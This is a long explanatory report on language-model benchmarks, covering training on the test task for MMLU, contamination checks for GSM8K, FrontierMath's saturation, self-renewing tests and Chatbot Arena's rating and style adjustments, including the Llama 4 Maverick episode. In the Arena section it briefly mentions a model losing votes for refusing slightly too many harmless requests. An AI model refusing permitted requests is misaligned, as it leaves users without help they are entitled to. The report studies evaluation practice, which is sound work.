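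If newer models had simply memorised MMLU's answers, they should have kept an advantage after the extra training, which contained no MMLU test questions for older models to memorise. ARC and HellaSwag provide more direct evidence. Testers usually run both in *cloze* form, in which the model does not see a list of options and the program checks which answer text the model scores as the most likely continuation. Newer models had no significant lead in that form, but they led by more than 11 points on each test when the team listed the same answers as options A to D.

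Conversely, when MMLU was put in cloze form, the lead of newer models fell from 6.8 points to a statistically insignificant 0.8. Much of their advantage on MMLU therefore came from being better at multiple-choice questions, and the scores do not show that they knew more than older models at equal compute. Particular models may still have been contaminated, but writing new questions in the same format will not make the comparison fair. On GPQA and MuSR, which Hugging Face had chosen partly because they were unlikely to have leaked, newer models also led until all the models were given the same preparation.

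The correction moved the 56 models an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and by as many as 16. Before the correction, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models, which were trained mostly on curated text with few such questions, did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three families scored about the same at equal compute.

It also affected claims about *emergence*, in which some abilities seem to be absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. On MMLU, older models began to beat chance at about the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, they did so at about the compute of Pythia 410M, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters. The smaller models already had some of the knowledge before this training but could not use it in multiple-choice format.

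### Is it cheating?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that training on the test task is legitimate, or at least unavoidable. Predicting the next token of web text is a poor match for what people want from a model, and much research aims to close that gap. They compare the practice to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Because nobody can reliably detect or forbid training on the test task, the team proposes giving all models the same preparation before comparing them.

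How much of a lead to discount depends on what the test is for. MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, so any lead that comes from skill with lettered options should be discounted. GSM8K is meant to measure the ability to solve arithmetic word problems, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of them may actually be better at solving them. Giving older and newer models the same training shows where the newer models' lead came from, but people who use a model as released still benefit from that lead.

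Comparing models at equal training compute also leaves out progress in getting the same performance from a smaller model. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B took similar amounts of compute to train, because the smaller model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion. The two perform about equally well, but the smaller one takes much less compute to run.

Giving the 56 models the same training before testing took about 10,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, while running the tests took about 400. This approach also requires access to each model's weights, or at least a way to train it further, which many commercial developers do not offer. Outsiders can still test those developers' models in different formats and see whether the ranking holds.

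### MMLU and MMLU-Pro in 2026

Leading developers have largely stopped reporting MMLU. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for scores from four of the highest-ranked models of August 2026 (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max) and found no MMLU score for any of them. The Indian company Sarvam AI did report an MMLU score of 90.6% for its Sarvam-105B, slightly above the MMLU team's 2020 estimate of expert accuracy.

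*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) argues that companies have little reason to give up a flawed benchmark on which their models look good, and that changing tests makes new results hard to compare with their earlier claims. Saturation gives the leading developers less reason to keep using MMLU, because a score around 90% no longer sets their models apart. A newer developer can still use MMLU to show that its model has broad knowledge, but not how far the model is behind the leaders.

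MMLU-Pro still allowed that comparison in August 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 91.6% and Sarvam-105B scored 81.7%. It has become much less useful for comparing the strongest models, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis has dropped it from its Intelligence Index, a widely cited average of several benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* still lists MMLU-Pro among the benchmarks whose results appear on individual model pages.

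## GSM8K: leaked questions, fresh copies and tests that renew themselves

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021 to test whether language models could solve school-level arithmetic problems that take several steps. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624, and a program checks only the final number.

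By June 2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K. The problems and their worked solutions had been online for more than two years, so some of the correct answers might have come from memory. On MMLU, leaked questions were unlikely to explain the average gap between older and newer models, but that analysis could not rule out that they had raised a particular model's score. Leakage can be checked more directly in school arithmetic, because writing new problems of the same kind takes no special expertise.

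### Ways to look for a leak

The simplest method is to search the training data for the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that developers commonly remove any training text that shares long sequences of words with a benchmark. This misses paraphrased or translated problems, so some developers also compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, to find passages that resemble a test question but use different words. Outsiders can't use either method on most commercial models because they have no access to the training data.

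The makers of a benchmark can add a canary string to its files, which is a long random sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string. If a finished model can complete the string, the files were probably in its training data. But a model that cannot complete it may still have seen the questions, because people copy questions into forum posts without the string, and a model can train on a file without memorising the string.

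Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so outsiders who can see a model's token probabilities can check how likely it is to produce the text of the test. A high probability is only a hint that the model was trained on the test, because text written in a common style may also be easy to predict. Researchers have probed coding models for memorised bug fixes in a similar way.

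The remaining methods change the test. Researchers can write a fresh copy with new questions, or keep the old questions and alter the names and numbers. If a model does worse on the new version, its original score was probably inflated, provided the new version is no harder. Most of the work in such a study goes into showing that the two versions are equally hard, or that the new one is easier.

### A fresh copy of GSM8K

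Zhang and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that supplies human-written data to AI developers. They paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The set cost about $180,000, and the writers were not allowed to use language models.

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one of that length. Another person then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team dropped it if the two answers differed. Models do worse with large numbers, so the team also discarded problems until the answers were about the same size as GSM8K's. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

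GSM1k closely matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. The team also tested two models too old to have seen GSM8K, and their scores differed little between the sets. That check is weaker because one of the models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

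Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while others did not. The table gives a selection of scores in per cent:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (long-context version) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | −3.5 |
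| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

Each set has more than 1,200 problems, so a drop of 4 points is statistically significant at any level of accuracy, and a drop of about 2.3 points is significant when accuracy is near 90%. Accuracy fell on the new problems for almost every size of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about as well on the new problems as on the old.

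Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from leaks. If they are right, a strong model can pass this check even after training on the test.

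The drops were also small compared with the models' scores on the new problems. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Memorised answers inflated some scores but cannot account for most of the progress on school arithmetic.

### Did the drops come from leaked questions?

To find out, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would produce the text of the GSM8K test set. For a problem made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, with c characters in total, they computed

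(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Dividing by the number of characters allows a comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Models that gave GSM8K a higher likelihood tended to drop more on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The link is statistically significant but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

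Individual models show why. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the GSM8K text the lowest likelihood of all the models and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops despite a fairly low likelihood. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about GSM8K solutions. Llemma's developers found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but the Llemma models' scores hardly dropped. A developer might also overfit without any leak, for example by training several versions of a model and releasing the one with the best GSM8K score.

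GSM1k was not designed to detect training on the test task, because a model that has practised on many word problems should do well on both GSM8K and a fresh copy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced the 19-point lead on GSM8K largely to such practice. That lead is more than twice the largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k.

A fresh copy must also stay private to remain fresh. Scale AI withheld GSM1k but committed to publishing it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different base models reached 95% accuracy.

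### Changing the names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, produced new problems more cheaply. The team, mostly from Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers and rules to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, then ran 25 models on them.

Google's Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best version of the test than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as a sign of fragile reasoning, because changing a name would not affect a pupil who understood the problems.

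Chance could produce a spread of that size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The expected spread is smaller if some templates are much easier for the model than others, but anyone who makes occasional slips will do better on some versions than on others. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made a similar statistical objection in a 2025 reply, *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*.

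Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 problems than the middle of their range on the altered versions. Changing only the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered the scores. Memorisation would have this effect, because a memorised answer stays correct when James becomes Peter but not when three pages become five. Harder arithmetic would also lower the scores, although the team kept the numbers in a similar range and checked that models could still calculate with them. The 21 results are also not independent, because every model answered the same 100 original problems and would benefit if those happened to contain convenient numbers.

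The two studies got different results for Llama 3 8B, which dropped by 5 to 6 points on GSM1k but hardly at all on GSM-Symbolic. Sample size may explain this, because a score of 75% on 100 original problems has a standard error of more than 4 points, which makes a 6-point drop hard to detect. Altered copies are also much less varied than new problems, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because each one follows the same steps as its original.

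Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell sharply for every model, in one case by more than 65%. Several models' scores did not recover when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question, though some weaker models improved considerably.

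The team hypothesized that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The kiwi problems do show that models were easily misled, but another possible explanation is that school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model may treat the remark about the small kiwis as a hint not to count them. In either case, the mistake is evidence of how well a model handles distractions and has little to do with leaked questions.

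Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, most of them without the long reasoning that RLVR later made standard. The strongest model in GSM-Symbolic was o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. More recently, *Brittlebench* found that misspellings in questions had little effect on Claude Opus 4.5. That is a different change to a different test, but it gives no reason to expect that changing the names in a question would greatly lower a modern model's score.

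### From GSM8K to MATH-500 and AIME

Developers moved on from GSM8K mainly because it had become too easy. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks. On 27 of them, at least one model had passed 80%, and 23 of the remaining 25 were from 2024 or 2025. Companies tended to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models scored highly on it. Deveci and Ataman write that it is generally unknown whether ability or contamination drives saturation.

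MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, followed GSM8K. Many developers reported scores on MATH-500, a random sample of 500 of its test problems. OpenAI researchers had set this sample aside in 2023 when they moved the rest of the test set into their training data. MATH-500 took less computing to run than the full test, but it was no harder and its answers were just as public. Because popular training collections overlapped with MATH, a high score could come from ability, leaks or both.

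Each year AIME has two new papers of 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it easily. A model whose training data ended before the competition cannot have seen the problems. But developers kept using old papers, and by the time Olmo 3.1 Think was tested on AIME 2024, the solutions had been online for well over a year. The test is also so short that a score of 80% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

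### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be much harder than these tests and to keep its answers out of training data. It launched in November 2024 with contributions from over 60 mathematicians. Its 300 original problems were split into three tiers, ranging from difficult undergraduate work to exploratory research that an early doctoral student might do. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them.

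In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each writer spent weeks on a short research project and condensed the result into one question with an answer that a program could check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, two problems were public and 48 private. A model taking the test can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a small program that returns its answer.

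The best score at launch was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Scores rose as follows:

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | original | about 5% |
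| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | revised | 97.6% |

The revised version has 41 private problems, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 correct answers and Claude Fable 5's to 37. Chance could easily produce a gap of three problems, so Tier 4 could no longer reliably rank the best models even before its last problem was solved.

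### Leaks, repairs or ability?

OpenAI had the opportunity to train on FrontierMath. It paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns 300 questions and has the solutions to all but 50. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20.

If leaked solutions had raised OpenAI's scores, its models should have done better on the 28 problems it had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the withheld ones. On the easier tiers, however, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier comparison, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, found that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved in two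 runs were among those withheld from OpenAI.

These samples are too small to rule out a modest effect. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is better evidence, because it scored 90.2% even though only OpenAI had access to the problems. Leaks are therefore a poor explanation for the saturation of Tier 4.

Changes to the test explain part of the rise. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token limit per problem tenfold because more and more models were hitting it. OpenAI later found more errors in the problems than expected, and Epoch AI began a review in which AI models flagged suspicious problems for mathematicians to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the resulting revision, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 the revision corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

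Those 19 problems made up 38% of the original Tier 4. If all of them had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score would have been 62%, and a score of 38% would have meant solving about three-fifths of the sound problems. Some of the faults were probably less serious, but the jump from 38% to 83% between versions still overstates how much the models improved.

Even so, most of the rise from 5% to 97.6% must come from ability, provided that includes skill at finding shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that contained much of the solution and was unknown to the problem's author. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to the intended one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and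 Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes contamination in research as a matter of degree. At one extreme a model reproduces a published solution, and at the other it combines known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians do all the time.

### Problems with no known answer

Epoch AI's next test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose these 68 for their importance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It has one attempt and $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models tested solved none.

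A model cannot memorise the solution to an unsolved problem, but this protection ends once someone publishes a solution. Epoch AI therefore plans to exclude problems solved before a model's *training cutoff*, the date on which its training data ends, and to compare all models on the rest. The drawback is that the test shrinks as more problems are solved.

Writing the proof in Lean also adds difficulty that has little to do with finding the idea. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A low score on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of formalising a proof.

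### Tests that renew their questions

Most benchmarks need questions with known answers, and their makers can stay ahead of leaks only by replacing the questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, both launched in 2024, took this approach.

LiveBench draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and it grades each answer against an objective solution, without an AI judge. In its instruction-following category, a model might have to summarise or simplify a recent news article while following checkable instructions like those in IFEval. The makers planned to add questions every month and replace the whole test about every six months. Updates in the first year were less frequent than planned, with releases in July, August and November 2024 and in April and May 2025.

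LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contest websites and records when each appeared, so testers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. One of DeepSeek's coding models, for example, did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards, which suggests that earlier ones were in its training data. Harder problems could also cause a drop, but that drop should start at the same date for every model, whereas the date of a drop caused by leaks should move with each model's cutoff.

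This only works while new problems keep arriving. The sixth release of LiveCodeBench had 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025, so a model with a later training cutoff could have seen all of them. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its Intelligence Index.

Even a regular supply of new questions would not have prevented saturation. Contest organisers set problems for people, whose ability changes little from year to year, so a model that improves will score higher on new problems as well as old ones. The format also stays the same, so developers can still train models on that kind of task. To separate the leading models again, benchmark makers have to add harder tasks, as LiveBench did in May 2025 with software jobs that require tools. Scores from before and after such a change cannot be compared directly.

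First Proof (2026), a recent example from research mathematics, sets ten new problems in each round and has experts grade the proofs. In the third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems on its own, and ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra, solved nine. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round, when ProofCouncil used an earlier model. Ten problems are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and the rounds may differ in difficulty. But the five systems in the third round solved all ten problems between them, leaving aside weaknesses in exposition and citation.

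## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public vote

In Chatbot Arena, the public asks the questions and judges the replies, so unlike LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, it doesn't need a supply of new questions with known answers to stay current. Researchers, mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023, and by early 2024 leading developers were citing its ratings. It has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

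### How votes become ratings

A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models, which the site chooses and labels only A and B. After reading the answers, or continuing the conversation, the visitor votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a voter cannot judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. The site calls each comparison a battle.

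*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on some 50 models by January 2024. About 77% of the conversations were in English, and most ended after a single exchange.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every model one rating and estimates all the ratings together. On the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players use, the probability that model A beats model B is

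P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A leads by 100 points, this gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1 / (1 + 0.562) ≈ 0.64,

so A should win about 64% of the votes. If B in turn leads C by 100 points, A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared the two. A program searches for the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings have a meaning, so adding 100 points to every model would change nothing.

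### Why developers turned to it

Chatbot Arena had no answer key to leak, and visitors wrote new prompts every day. It also had no maximum score, since a better model could always win more votes. Most of its prompts were open-ended requests, as were most of InstructGPT's customer prompts. Multiple-choice tests leave out requests of this kind.

The prompts still limit how well the site can distinguish between models. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics and had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations, which is indistinguishable from an even split on 30 prompts. So even a leaderboard with no maximum score can stop distinguishing between the leading models if visitors mostly ask for things that all of them do well.

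### What voters can and cannot judge

A vote records which answer someone preferred. Voters can tell whether a poem pleased them, whether the model understood their request and whether it refused something harmless, but they are less reliable on facts. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of battles again, spending three to five minutes on each and checking the answers with a search engine. Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90%. The team attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

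Such mistakes make models look closer in ability than they are. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the public's votes against Llama 2 13B, a far weaker model, but it won 87% of one expert's votes and 89% of the other's. On the Elo scale, the public's votes give it a lead of about 250 points, and the experts' votes give it leads of about 330 and 370. The better model still wins here, but voters' mistakes could easily hide a small lead in accuracy.

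In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers. The raters preferred those with factual errors to those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Staff at Surge AI, a company that sells human-written data and ratings to AI developers, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, the highest rate of the estimates here. In one battle, the winning answer invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Taken literally, the 52% figure would mean the votes were no better than chance, since choosing between two answers at random would produce about 50% disagreement. The graduate students' results contradict that. Surge AI may have looked at more closely matched answers or counted ties as disagreements, and it has a commercial interest in expert ratings.

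The rankings also depend on who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose requests may differ from those of a hospital or a law firm. They also noted that the votes measured helpfulness but not safety.

### Taking style out of the score

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above several models that most people considered more capable. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, examined the model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed the result partly to GPT-4o mini's many lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing slightly too many requests.

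LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, then estimated how much of each model's rating came from style. The method, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), adds four variables to the Bradley–Terry regression: the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. If p is the probability that A wins, the regression becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

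The β terms are the models' strengths, each z is a difference in style, and each γ is the weight voters give it. For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalised the variables so that their weights could be compared. The adjusted ranking uses only the β terms.

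Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the other three had a weight above 0.031. If the normalised unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 Elo points, which means it would win 56% of the time when the two models are equally strong.

The adjustment moved several models a long way. Models with overlapping error ranges can share a rank, so more than one began in sixth place:

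| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The regression does not show why voters liked long answers. If a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, the adjustment may attribute some of the improvement to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. The adjustment also removes only the effects of features that someone has thought to measure. The site later extended it to emojis and emotional tone, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes. It does not correct for confident factual errors, because they have no particular length or layout.

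### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. Meta's launch post reported an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. That score put Maverick above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

Researchers then noticed in the fine print of Meta's documentation that the model on the site was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality", as *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* recounts. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

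Two days after the release, LMArena said in a statement that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. The software developer Simon Willison reposted the statement, which he dates to 8 April (Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to rank the downloadable version and announced stricter rules. In the battles, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

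By 11 April the downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard. It was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, as Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes. Meta denied cheating. In a statement quoted by AI News, a spokesperson called the experimental model "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

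A difference of about 30 places is too large to be due to chance. Voters really did prefer the experimental version's answers, but developers could learn little from its rating about the version Meta was giving away. The gap between the two suggests how much a company could gain by tuning a model for the site's voters.

### Private tests and the luck of the best score

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that Maverick was part of a wider problem. The paper combined several datasets covering two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the battles came from the site's public releases. To find unreleased models, the researchers also collected 5,800 battles directly from the site and recorded the models' replies about their identity. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard,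 as the paper disclosed.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that companies could test several unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena under false names, see their scores and publish only the variant they chose. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to Llama 4, plus 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that read images, and Google tested ten. The paper found no private variants from academic labs.

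Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten such variants and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. Some ratings will be too high and others too low by chance. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winning variant's rating will be about 15 points too high. With 27 variants, the excess rises to about 20 points.

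A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. When two models are evenly matched, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Elo points. The win rate has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points after n votes, which makes the standard error of the rating roughly

347 / √n.

That comes to 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000, if no votes are ties.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% range of about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap was not unusual. LMArena correctly argued from the overlapping ranges that the two results were consistent, but a company that can publish the higher score still benefits. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with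 nine models between them. That gap is just over two standard errors and may partly reflect a real difference between the variants.

The dispute over the size of the effect was sharper. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports two inconsistent simulation results, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The site's organisers objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores varied. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports that in the organisers' own simulation, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes raised the best score by only about 11 points. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate is plausible as the effect of luck alone.

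LMArena added that this error shrinks as new votes arrive, and that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help companies find their best variant. The first claim is correct, but the second depends on what "best" means, because the variant that wins on the site is the one its voters like most. If they like it for its length or cheerful tone, new votes from the same public will confirm its high rating. The lasting advantage of private testing therefore comes from fitting the site's audience. Neither side's simulation measures this advantage, because both simulate chance errors.

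Willison objected that the unpublished scores were also valuable information, since they would show how well a company's models usually do.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. Since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Singh and colleagues said they had learned about the testing of multiple variants only after writing to the organisers in November 2024. If few developers knew they could test several variants, the policy could have favoured those who did, even though it applied to everyone.

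### Unequal access to prompts

Battles also give developers training data. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small start-up.

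LMArena replied that open models had received 40.9% of the votes, not the 8.8% its critics had suggested. The two sides were largely using different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with downloadable weights (29.7%), which together make 38.6%. LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to make the site better to use.

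Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. In the prompts that Cohere received, 7.3% of those from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, with different shares of it from the site. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from the site with an AI judge:

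| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on Arena-Hard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper's summary reports as a "112%" gain. LMArena objected that no human had voted in this experiment. The same gain might not appear in real battles, although the prompts came from the site and Arena-Hard predicts the site's ranking well. The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than the team suggested, because more chat data would add little knowledge even if it made the model a better assistant.

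### Models that stopped appearing

Chatbot Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. The share was somewhat higher among open models (88% of those with downloadable weights and 89% of the fully open-source ones) than among proprietary models (80%).

Removing a model can distort the ranking because Bradley–Terry assumes that battles from different periods measure the same thing, and the prompts changed considerably. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would have had little chance to show it. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. However, the simulated models had very uneven abilities, with one beating another 90% of the time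 on the first task and only 20% on the second. The simulation shows that the distortion can happen, but not how large it was on the real site.

### The new rules

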